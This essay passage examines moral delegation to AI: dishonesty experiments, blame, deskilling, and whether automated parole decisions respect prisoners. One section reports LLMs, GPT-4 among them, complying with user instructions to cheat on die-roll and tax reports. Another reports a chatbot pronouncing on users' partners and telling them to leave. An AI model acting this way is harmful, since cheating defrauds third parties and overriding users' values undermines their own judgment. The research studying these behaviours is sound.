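Vagueness could explain the order of the rows. A participant who turns a dial towards profit can guess what the machine will do, but he doesn't have to write down a lie, as he would with a rule like "if the die shows 2, report 6". Honesty also dropped when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because those people had to spell out the lie, but distance might.

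For the 15% figure, the researchers counted people as honest only if they set the dial all the way to accuracy. That is one of seven settings, so about 14% of people turning the dial at random would count as honest. Some of those counted as cheats may not have known what the middle settings did. But random turning doesn't fit the rest of the data. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, far more than chance would produce. The differences between the methods also held up when the researchers looked at how much people overstated their rolls.

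Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the experiments do not directly show that people felt less guilty. They infer from what people did that delegating reduced moral discomfort. This inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Some participants may have treated the dial as part of a game whose designers had offered "profit" as an acceptable choice.

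If the explanation is right, it matters how the corrections department wrote its instructions. An official who tells a contractor to build something that keeps arrests down has set a goal, and he never has to say how many harmless men he would keep in prison to prevent one arrest. If he instead signs a document setting the cut-off at 20%, he has written a rule whose effects anyone can work out. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding systems that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

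### Agents that rarely refuse

People usually instruct today's AI systems in ordinary language, as they would a person. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. In a second task, they earned money, reported their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, against 85.0% for a human agent.

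GPT-4 followed instructions to cheat far more often than human agents did. The researchers gave the instructions to both, and the human agents could earn a bonus for following them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the human agents complied in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, according to the Max Planck Institute. GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. GPT-4 also obeyed instructions written for humans, and many humans still refused instructions written for GPT-4, so the difference was not due to people writing more bluntly to chatbots.

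GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also mostly complied. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness did little to stop these three newer models in the die-roll task. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's own instructions that forbade misreporting the rolls, but a person who wants to cheat won't add one. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent ones may refuse more often. Some newer models always refused to break the law in the insider-trading scenario described earlier, but that result doesn't show how they would handle a dishonest tax return.

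Besides affecting the result, a human agent's refusal shows the person who gave the order that someone else thinks it is wrong. She then has to drop the idea or insist on it. If the corrections department asked its staff to find reasons to refuse parole to everyone from Marsh's neighbourhood, some of them would object, and one might call a newspaper. An automated system does not object to a setting that lowers those prisoners' chances, so the official who chose the setting may never have to defend it to anyone. In another of the team's studies, people could choose a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents in both cases, but were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

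### Dividing ten dollars

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) tested whether an AI can ease people's consciences even when it has little to do. The experiment used the dictator game, in which one person divides money, here $10, and the other has to accept the split. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose it, and those who did gave the recipient significantly less.

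People with a generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI, and they would have been expected to give more without it, so the AI did not simply attract selfish people. Tontrup and Sprigman think that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and therefore gain more from sharing the responsibility. People who assigned more of the responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to use it. Other participants could instead use an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure. This comparison helps separate the effect of handing responsibility to something that seems like an agent from the effect of dealing with the recipient through a computer.

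If this is right, being conscientious does not protect people from feeling less responsible when they delegate. A board member who lies awake over her decisions has more reason to want the system to recommend detention than a colleague who never thinks about a case again.

Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that it made people less selfish in a game where members of a group must each give up money to avoid a loss that would hit all of them. Acting through a machine may affect people differently when their own money depends on everyone cooperating than when they can keep whatever they don't give away.

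### Blame from other people

The experiments so far concern how people see themselves, but delegation might also protect them from the anger of others. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of its rival Lufthansa noticed that fares had jumped, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tests whether delegating to a machine does shield people from blame.

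In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people solved visual puzzles. Each participant's answers could earn money for someone else. Participants chose whether to let their own answers count or to delegate the task. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could reward or fine the participant by up to €4, and had to say in advance what she would do if the task succeeded or failed, with or without delegation.

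When the result was good, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. When it was bad, people who had relied on their own answers received 8.53 units on average, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96. Among those who could delegate to a person, the averages were 7.29 without delegation and 8.26 with it, a difference too small to show that delegating had an effect.

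Feier and colleagues describe this as shifting blame, but the average participant was not fined in any of these cases. Those who had delegated to a machine received a reward about 44 cents larger after failing, a difference that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Feier and colleagues also test the human and machine groups separately, without showing that the two gaps differ, so the claim that delegating to a machine shifts blame better than delegating to a person is weaker than it looks.

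Other evidence on blame is mixed. Some researchers have found that people feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that participants generally blamed AI agents about as much as they blamed humans or corporations. The odd exception was that they blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and no harm followed. The researchers' best guess is that people avoid blaming a machine for real harm because that might leave no person responsible. If so, the public may still blame an official who uses an automated system to avoid responsibility.

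Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment did not seem to delegate because they expected to be excused. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegation was how badly people thought they had done on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate. Similarly, about half of the people in the second die-roll study used the machine, whether it took explicit rules or a vague goal, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer options to attract more people. The experiments give better evidence that people behave worse once they have delegated than that they delegate in order to behave worse.

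### From the laboratory to the parole board

The stakes in these experiments were tiny: participants who cheated as much as possible at dice earned only an extra 25 cents. People may do things for 25 cents, or in what they see as a game, that they would never do to a prisoner. Larger stakes could make them more careful, or could give them more reason to avoid responsibility. The charity experiment offers weak evidence for the second possibility, since it only compared a small real donation with an imaginary one.

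In the charity experiment and the dictator game, most people didn't delegate. After trying it, 74% of the people in the natural-language die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. A parole board member may not have that choice, because her department may require her to use the system. The first die-roll study, in which delegation was compulsory, is closest to her situation, and people cheated just as much there as when delegation was voluntary.

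But a board member who agrees with "detain" usually gains relief from a hard choice, without cheating anyone or making money, so the charity experiment is a better guide to her behavior than the dice experiment. She may also agree for reasons unrelated to responsibility, including automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough.

Relief from responsibility isn't always bad. Someone who decides fifty cases a week may do it better if she doesn't go home feeling guilty about each one. Passing a decision to a colleague can bring the same relief, but then the colleague has to answer for it. If the arguments about machine judgment are right, a system can't answer for anything, so when she passes the decision to a system, she feels less responsible and nobody else becomes more responsible.

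The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, not professional judges, parole officials or military officers. Professionals have training and a public role, sign their orders, and may later have to explain their reasons to a court, all of which should make it harder for them to shed responsibility. But they also make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, often in a hurry and under pressure from a manager to clear cases. A ten-minute experiment on choosing between two charities can therefore tell us little about officials who have been approving cases for years.

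## What decision-makers lose when they stop making moral decisions

A parole board member who has approved a system's verdicts for ten years may have become worse at judging cases herself. She may also have stopped thinking of what happens to prisoners as her responsibility. A ten-minute experiment could not detect either change, and both would be hard for her to notice because the work still gets done and she still signs every decision.

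### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling in 2015. She borrowed the concept of deskilling from sociologists who had studied how automatic machinery took over the work of machinists and craftsmen and devalued skills they had spent years learning. Vallor argued that the same could happen to moral skill.

Her argument starts from the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that people learn moral judgment much as they learn a craft, by practicing it. No rule specifies how much a prisoner's remorse should count, or when a fluent apology should raise suspicion. Board members learn this by deciding many cases, finding out what happened afterward, and hearing from colleagues who think they got one wrong. In time they notice the important details without having to look for them. Practical wisdom, the ability to decide well where rules don't settle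 the matter, depends on skills like these. If a system makes the decisions, board members no longer get the practice or the feedback, so experienced members lose their skills and new members never develop them.

Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, expects moral deskilling to happen unless people work to prevent it. Vallor also left the outcome open, but thought market and cultural pressures did not favour the better one. Technology could also train moral skill. For instance, a program might show a board member two similar prisoners whom she treated differently and prompt her to explain why.

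Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. But a board member with a good risk-assessment system still needs her own judgment to recognise a case the system has got wrong, and somebody needs judgment to decide whether 20% is the right cut-off. If her moral judgment has weakened, she may see nothing wrong, whereas a sailor whose GPS fails will usually find out that he is lost.

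### Evidence from endoscopy

Researchers have measured very little of what decision-makers lose when they stop making moral decisions. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers on how digital technology may harm people's thinking. Only 21 of them concerned recent AI tools, and most of those relied on self-reports. They dealt mainly with abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, not moral judgment.

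The nearest thing to a measurement of this loss comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without the software at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres began using it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

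In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats this as a signal that needs further testing. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the later months. Even if the software caused the fall, a drop within three months might mean that doctors had got used to looking less carefully, not that they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

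A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

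This doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors' figures are uncertain enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points. The software made no clear difference to them even while they had it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. It is still uncertain whether endoscopists lose skill at all.

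If they do, the finding would carry over to moral judgment only if people keep up that skill mainly at work. Endoscopists look for adenomas only at work, but a board member also makes moral choices every day as a parent, neighbour or friend, which may keep her judgment in use. Very little in private life resembles deciding how long to imprison a stranger, though.

She would also need to have had useful practice in the job before the system was introduced. An endoscopist can check what she removed against the laboratory's report. A parole board hears about it when someone it released attacks another person, but if it detains Marsh, it will never learn whether he would have reoffended. Board members may have learned caution from years of such one-sided feedback without getting any better at judging. If so, they have less skill to lose than Vallor's argument suggests.

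Testing any of this would require a way to measure moral skill, and people can't count good moral judgments the way they count adenomas. One possible test, which nobody appears to have tried, is to give board members the same kind of invented files every year, without a score, and record which considerations they notice and whether a change of wording alters their verdicts.

### Effective responsibility

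A board member could keep all her skill and still lose her sense of "effective responsibility", a phrase Susienka takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey wrote in 1937 that democracies start to break down when people lose this sense because they feel that their contribution doesn't matter. He thought every adult should help to form the values that people live by together, partly for the good of society and partly because taking part helps a person develop.

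Susienka applies this to automated decisions. A board member who has to tell Marsh that he will spend four more years in prison may begin to wonder whether ten years is a reasonable sentence for robbery. If she only passes on a verdict from the screen, she has less occasion to wonder, even if she would have reached the same verdict. Applying a law to a particular person therefore helps people keep questioning whether the law is good. Susienka fears that people who give this up will come to believe they have nothing to contribute, which she regards as damaging to their dignity as well as to public life.

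Her argument is weaker for citizens than for officials. Hardly any citizens have decided a parole case, and most probably feel little responsibility for the ones their boards decide. Software that replaced the board would take the decision from a few officials, not from the public. If the department published its cut-off, the public might have more say than before. Dewey was also describing people who felt shut out, while a department that buys a system has chosen to give up the decision. The comparison with Dewey better fits another of Susienka's cases, in which software works out what people want from their data and acts on it without asking them.

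Susienka also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI, and she suspects that mistrust between people helps explain this support. If she is right, detachment from public life is both a partial cause and a result of delegation, which will make her prediction hard to test. The delegation experiments also do not show that feeling less responsible for one decision spreads to the rest of civic life.

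### Asking a chatbot who is in the wrong

People also hand over moral decisions when no employer has asked them to. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models rate each conversation for "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the chatbot's values would override the user's own. A case would count as moderate if the user regularly asks the chatbot whether she is a good person, and as severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance.

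Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases a day. The risk was greatest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with under 1% of those about software, though these figures also include the risk of false beliefs and of letting the chatbot run one's personal affairs.

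In the 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgments, users nearly always asked the chatbot directly for a verdict, most often on someone they knew. In some of the worst conversations, the chatbot called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave. Users rarely argued with it.

These are measures of risk, and Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly ended up with a value judgment that was not her own. But they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may not know it. They did find users who regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, and who said things like "it wasn't me". The study also didn't compare these users with people who take the same questions to a friend or a priest. It looked at single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's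 judgment weakened over months of asking.

In separate data from users who left feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval may therefore teach it to give verdicts. These riskier conversations also seem to have become more common in that data between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

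### How a well-behaved machine could make selfishness pay

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how a society could become more selfish even if no individual's judgment or character changed. In the model, people use AI agents to deal with one another, and each side of a deal either cooperates or cheats. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other side gets nothing.

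Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than they could get by cheating. But they can't tell which kind of person they are dealing with. If the other side will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 6*q* and cheating is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so they cooperate only if *q* is at least one half. When conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone cheats and gets 1.

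Ao and Wu then add a "moral AI", which simply means an agent that cannot cheat. Anyone who uses it shows the other side that she will cooperate, and a conditional cooperator on the other side will then cooperate too. If one person in three is a conditional cooperator, the model's formulas give these results:

| Group | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people, with an unrestricted AI | 67% | 1.8 |
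| Conditional cooperators, with an unrestricted AI | 13% | 1.4 |
| Conditional cooperators, with the moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |

Nobody gets less than before, but selfish people do best, because they can cheat everyone who uses the moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher payoffs gradually become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from one in three towards one in six. At that level, the moral AI is no longer worth using and everyone cheats again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at one in three.

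Ao and Wu point out that this is a change in the mix of people, not an erosion of anyone's morals. The result is only theoretical, and the model leaves out families, schools and religions, which pass on values that bring no advantage. The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, everyone may end up using the moral AI and turning away anyone who doesn't, which leaves selfish people with no advantage, though they can keep it in other possible outcomes. The model hardly fits a parole board, which isn't making a deal with Marsh, but it would apply to people who let AI agents negotiate or trade for them.

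### Guilt that does no good

Some philosophers think people can benefit from giving up certain moral decisions. John Danaher argues that handing tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss, to machines can spare people guilt that does no good. Suppose two patients with equal claims need the last intensive-care bed. The doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, although she could not have saved both and her guilt does nothing for the one who died. If a machine chooses, one patient still dies, but the doctor suffers less.

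The delegation experiments support part of this, since people who handed over a choice reported feeling less responsible for it. That relief could matter a great deal to a doctor who makes such choices every week, because repeated distress over them can become moral injury, a lasting harm.

But her guilt may do some good. It may lead her to talk to the dead patient's family or to demand more beds from the hospital's managers. If nobody at the hospital feels bad about the shortage, it may last longer. Susienka thinks nobody should be unmoved by a life-changing decision about another person. A hospital can also ease the burden without a machine, by giving the choice to a committee or drawing lots.

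Danaher's argument also covers only a small part of what institutions automate. Most parole decisions are not tragic in his sense, because one answer is better than the other even if it is hard to find. A board member who feels uneasy about keeping Marsh in prison has a reason to read his file again. A department that spares her that unease also makes it less likely that anyone will catch a mistake.

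### Saving judgment for harder cases

Delegating routine decisions might also leave people with more attention for difficult ones. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload deplete. They think people should normally avoid systems whose workings they can't inspect, but may use one if they would otherwise run out of the judgment they need for the decisions ahead. People have to know their limits and be honest about them to tell when this exception applies.

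Delegation can save experts' time without making results worse. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. These figures don't show what the radiologists did with the time they saved.

A parole department could spend the time that automation saves on harder cases, or it could employ fewer people. In the past, automation has eventually created new kinds of work for human experts. Vallor argues in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* that current technical, political and economic conditions may well break this pattern. Susienka also warns that using AI to clear backlogs gives institutions less reason to hire and train people.

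People also learn from routine cases. Wood and Rebera observe that a veteran commander can decide quickly and with little effort in a situation that would use up much of a novice's judgment. The veteran presumably gained some of his experience from easier decisions. If software decides all the easy parole cases, new board members will have to decide the hard ones without that practice.

Someone also has to recognise which cases are routine. Marsh's looks routine because his score is well above the cut-off. It might be a hard case if he had a firm job offer, or if the shopkeeper he robbed had written to ask the board to release him, but the system records neither. The board would have to read the file to find out about them, which is much of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

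Parole board members could keep in practice by writing down their own view of each case before they see the score. Sánchez proposes something similar for doctors, who would form their own hypothesis first and then treat the system's output as one piece of evidence, though nobody has yet shown that this improves results for patients. A board that worked this way would save very little time, so a department that bought its system to clear cases faster has little reason to encourage it.

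## What a person is owed even when the automated decision is correct

Delegation may harm Marsh as well as the board members, and Susienka thinks it can harm him even if the system is right about him. In her article's abstract, she says that a machine decision can be an injustice in itself even when experts agree with it, but in most of the article she makes the weaker claim that such decisions risk degrading the person's dignity.

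### From the board's duties to Marsh's complaint

Her argument has five steps:

1. Some roles carry duties to particular people. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendant in her court, and a doctor owes care to her patient.
2. Those duties include recognition respect, which people owe to anyone simply as a person.
3. To show recognition respect in a decision about someone's life or liberty, a moral agent must endorse the decision for this person, aware of what it will mean for him.
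4. An automated system cannot do that.
5. So if a system decides and nobody endorses the result, the affected person does not get what he has a claim to, even if the result is correct.

To endorse the decision to detain Marsh, a board member would have to be willing to say that she is keeping him in prison. If she reads "detain" off the screen, she has only reported a result. Susienka adds that a group can spread responsibility so thinly that no member notices having any. Officials, data scientists and board members all contributed to Marsh's detention, yet each could truthfully say that they never decided to detain him.

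People can fail this standard too. A tired board member who approves forty files before lunch has not endorsed any of those decisions, but one who reads Marsh's file and thinks about him before agreeing with the system has endorsed the decision. The argument therefore supports attentive decision-makers, not just human ones, and it allows them to use a system's advice.

Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in a limited sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can take responsibility for anything. This is relevant to a possible objection that the fourth step simply assumes AI systems are not agents. She also argues that even a system that could take responsibility would lack the obligations people have to one another. A board member can fall ill, lose a child or go to prison herself, so she knows what it is like to depend on somebody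 else's decision. Some lawyers make a related point about juries, whose members could one day stand trial, and some opponents of autonomous weapons make one about being killed by a machine.

The five steps also apply to favorable decisions. If the screen shows "release" and nobody thinks about Marsh, the board has failed him in the same way, though he is unlikely to mind. Susienka could reply that the board still owed him its attention but that he lost little by not getting it. She could also limit the argument to decisions that impose a burden, since those most need to be justified to the person who bears it. Her main examples, a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, both do.

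### Respect and esteem

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who asked in 1977 how everyone can deserve equal respect when some people plainly deserve more than others. He answered that "respect" names two attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes recognition respect as a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to limit one's conduct accordingly. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character, close to esteem, and it comes in degrees. The board may have less appraisal respect for Marsh because he robbed a shop, but he is as much a person as the shopkeeper, so he has the same claim to recognition respect.

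On this definition, recognition respect concerns how people deliberate, not what they feel. The encyclopedia similarly notes that nobody can have a duty to feel the awe that some philosophers think a person's worth inspires, because awe is involuntary. Marsh is better understood as having a claim to the board's serious consideration, which a calm member can give him, although Susienka sometimes writes as if he had a claim to the board's distress.

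The encyclopedia also creates a difficulty for the third step, because it says that laws and institutions can express respect, as a ban on torture does, or disrespect, as slavery did. A statute might release every robber after two-thirds of his sentence if he has obeyed the prison rules, with a computer working out the date and printing the papers. Nobody would have considered what the date means for Marsh, but it is hard to see how anyone would have wronged him. Susienka could say that the legislators showed him respect when they wrote the rule, and that they left nothing for anyone to judge. Parole is different because the law requires a board to weigh his case.

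If that were the whole answer, the state could remove Marsh's complaint by abolishing the board and enacting "detain above 20%" as law. Susienka would not accept this, because she thinks a special relationship strengthens a claim that everyone already has. She would need to explain why the formula wrongs Marsh when the fixed release date does not. One possible reason is that the release date depends on his own conduct under a rule he could have known in advance, while the score also depends on what other people did.

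### Judged by what other people did

Susienka objects to being judged by her postcode or her parents' actions. She borrows an example from Nassim JafariNaimi, who criticises a philosophical puzzle about whether to drop a fat man in front of a runaway trolley to save other people. Readers learn only the man's weight, and JafariNaimi thinks they would react differently if he were somebody's teenage brother.

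But human judges also generalise from groups. A board member who thinks that Marsh will probably stay sober because he has a job waiting is relying on what she has seen other prisoners do. Anyone who predicts what a person will do usually relies partly on how similar people have behaved. If this wrongs Marsh, then even careful boards have wronged prisoners by making such predictions.

Adding facts about Marsh helps only up to a point. Suppose the state has 40,000 old records, and each yes-or-no fact about him matches half of those that remain. After four facts, 2,500 records still match him. After ten, about 39 do, and after sixteen there is probably nobody left. So the more closely people have to resemble Marsh, the less evidence there is for a forecast. Real systems partly avoid this problem by estimating the effect of each fact separately, but that requires assuming that a job offer affects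 Marsh much as it affected everyone else.

A person who claims a right to individual judgment is asking, in part, for the decision-maker to look at everything relevant, such as the job offer or the shopkeeper's letter that Marsh's score leaves out. A machine could do this, and a language model that reads the whole file might do it better than a board with ten minutes. The other part is harder to automate. Marsh can say what he intends to do if the board releases him, and a board member can treat this as a commitment from someone who has a choice, as well as evidence about how likely he is to offend, though she would be naive to ignore how often people fail to keep such commitments.

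### A hearing, reasons and mercy

The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that a court's judgment differs from other decisions in how the affected person takes part, which is by presenting evidence and arguments for a decision in his favour. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says that legal procedures treat people with respect because they assume that a person has his own view of how the law applies to him. On both accounts, a hearing has value beyond the information it produces.

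The information-gathering part is easy to add to a machine process. Marsh could speak into a microphone, and the system could take his words into account. It would be listening in Waldron's sense only if it could respond to an argument as an argument, and language models sometimes change their verdicts when only the wording changes. But if a human board has made up its mind before Marsh walks in, his twenty minutes of talking achieve nothing, and he would have got more from a machine that his evidence could sway.

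Reasons raise a similar problem. A system can report that Marsh's two earlier arrests added nine points to his score, and this may explain its decision more accurately than a judge could explain hers. Judges sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones, and nobody can check directly. But a board member who tells Marsh that she is refusing parole because he still blames the shopkeeper has committed herself to that reason. He can tell her that she misunderstood him, her colleagues can ask why she released someone who said the same thing, and she may have to admit that she was wrong. Nobody is committed in this way to the reasons in the system's report unless an official adopts them.

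Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules require or the person deserves. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a judge's conscience as the ability to recognize when a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and avoid it by lawful means, though it adds that conscience rarely plays a part. A machine that applied the parole policy perfectly would never identify a reason to depart from it.

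Mercy can be arbitrary. If the chair of the board spares Marsh because he reminds her of her nephew, the next prisoner has a fair grievance. If she spares him because his mother is dying, she has a reason that applies to other prisoners, and the department could write it into the policy for a machine to follow. But nobody can list every such reason in advance, so there is some value in having a person who can notice a new one. Programming the system to release one prisoner in fifty at random would not serve the same purpose, because nobody would have decided to spare the prisoners it released.

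In each case, a machine can supply much of what is useful: more facts, a chance to speak, an explanation, even exceptions to the rule. But it can't supply a person who takes Marsh's side of the story seriously and accepts responsibility for the answer. The four claims therefore give Susienka less independent support than they seem to, because the part of each claim that a machine can't meet is mostly the recognition she began with.

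### The robot court experiments

Several experiments have tested whether the public considers machine judges fair. The most detailed are in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). Each participant read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith lost his case. In the first, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the second, a court denied him bail on a drugs charge. In the third, he got the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

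The researchers varied three other things at random. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not, and in the algorithm's hearing he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either easy to understand or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. The second experiment used only the bail story.

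| Effect on the average fairness rating | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision as about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that courts could use it to make machine judges acceptable.

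The two safeguards did not close the gap between a human and a machine following the same procedure, because they raised the ratings of human judges as well. The algorithm scored 0.52 below the human when neither gave John a hearing and 0.65 below when both did, although the difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance. A human judge who refuses to hear the defendant and can't explain her decision is also a low standard to match, though it is realistic in some settings because officials decide many cases on paper.

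The gap was about the same size for the camera as for the prison sentence. If people mainly objected to machines because machines can't give recognition, the gap should have been larger where a man stood to lose ten more years of his life. In the bail story, the researchers estimated that beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that John felt able to voice his arguments for 2%. These estimates depend on assumptions the researchers could not test, but they suggest that people would think better of machine judges if they believed the machines were accurate.

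That result counts against Susienka's argument but does not refute it. Participants were not asked whether anyone had taken responsibility for the decision. "Understandable" meant that anyone could trace the decision through a flowchart, not that someone gave John a reason. Participants were also reading about a stranger, so the results do not show how it feels to be the person being judged. And a person can be owed something even if the public doesn't mind its absence.

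More recent studies have added a human reviewer. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people thought AI judges were less fair than human judges, both in their procedures and in "interactional" fairness, which usually means treating people respectfully and explaining the decision. Interactional fairness is closer to dignity than a general rating of fairness is. People rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

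*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) followed up the robot court study with two experiments involving 7,651 people. The fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared when a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge barely looked at the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a bad automated process look legitimate. On Susienka's account, a judge who barely looks at the case gives the defendant almost nothing. Participants were satisfied anyway, so public approval is a poor test of whether an institution has shown someone recognition respect.

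### When the machine looks fairer than the board

Suppose Marsh is Black, and last year the same board refused him parole but released a white prisoner with a similar record. He may reasonably prefer the machine. He would find it hard to take seriously the claim that a human decision respects his dignity, since the board's decision insulted him.

Good evidence supports his suspicion. *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?* (Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, 2020) reports that judges' implicit biases are often sizable and unconscious, and that attempts to curb them may fail, especially in courts with heavy caseloads. Bias in a judge is also hard to prove. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Chen and colleagues, points out that nobody can reliably test a judge by giving her the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. Anyone with access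 to a program can quickly run that test on it.

The program may be biased too. According to Susienka, COMPAS wrongly marked black people as likely to reoffend more often than white people, and wrongly cleared white people more often than black people, though the company that owns it disputes many of the criticisms. Language models may be no better. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that models trained on past judgments inherit the biases in them and sometimes make them worse. If a prejudiced board were replaced by a program trained on its old decisions, Marsh could face the same prejudice, though he would have a better chance of proving it if the department let someone check the program.

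People with reason to distrust the courts do not necessarily prefer machines, either. In the 2026 follow-up, adding a human judge closed the fairness gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals, who on average still thought a human judge who used an algorithm was less fair than one who worked without it. The published summary does not explain why. Black liberals may have expected the algorithm to be biased as well. The average is also weak evidence about Marsh, who has met this particular board.

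His objection works even on Susienka's own terms. A board member who despises Marsh does not see him as a moral equal, so she does not give him recognition respect. The machine does not give it either, but it doesn't despise him. If he can choose only between the two, recognition respect gives him no reason to choose the board. If the machine is also more accurate or consistent, that may be enough reason to choose it.

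Susienka largely concedes this. She does not want to stop people who want AI judges from having them, and gives the example of someone who has suffered repeated bias in a country that has long applied its laws unequally. She also accepts that automation may sometimes be the best option overall, provided that institutions are honest about what they are giving up. But she worries that a society that turns to machines because its officials are prejudiced may stop trying to reduce that prejudice.

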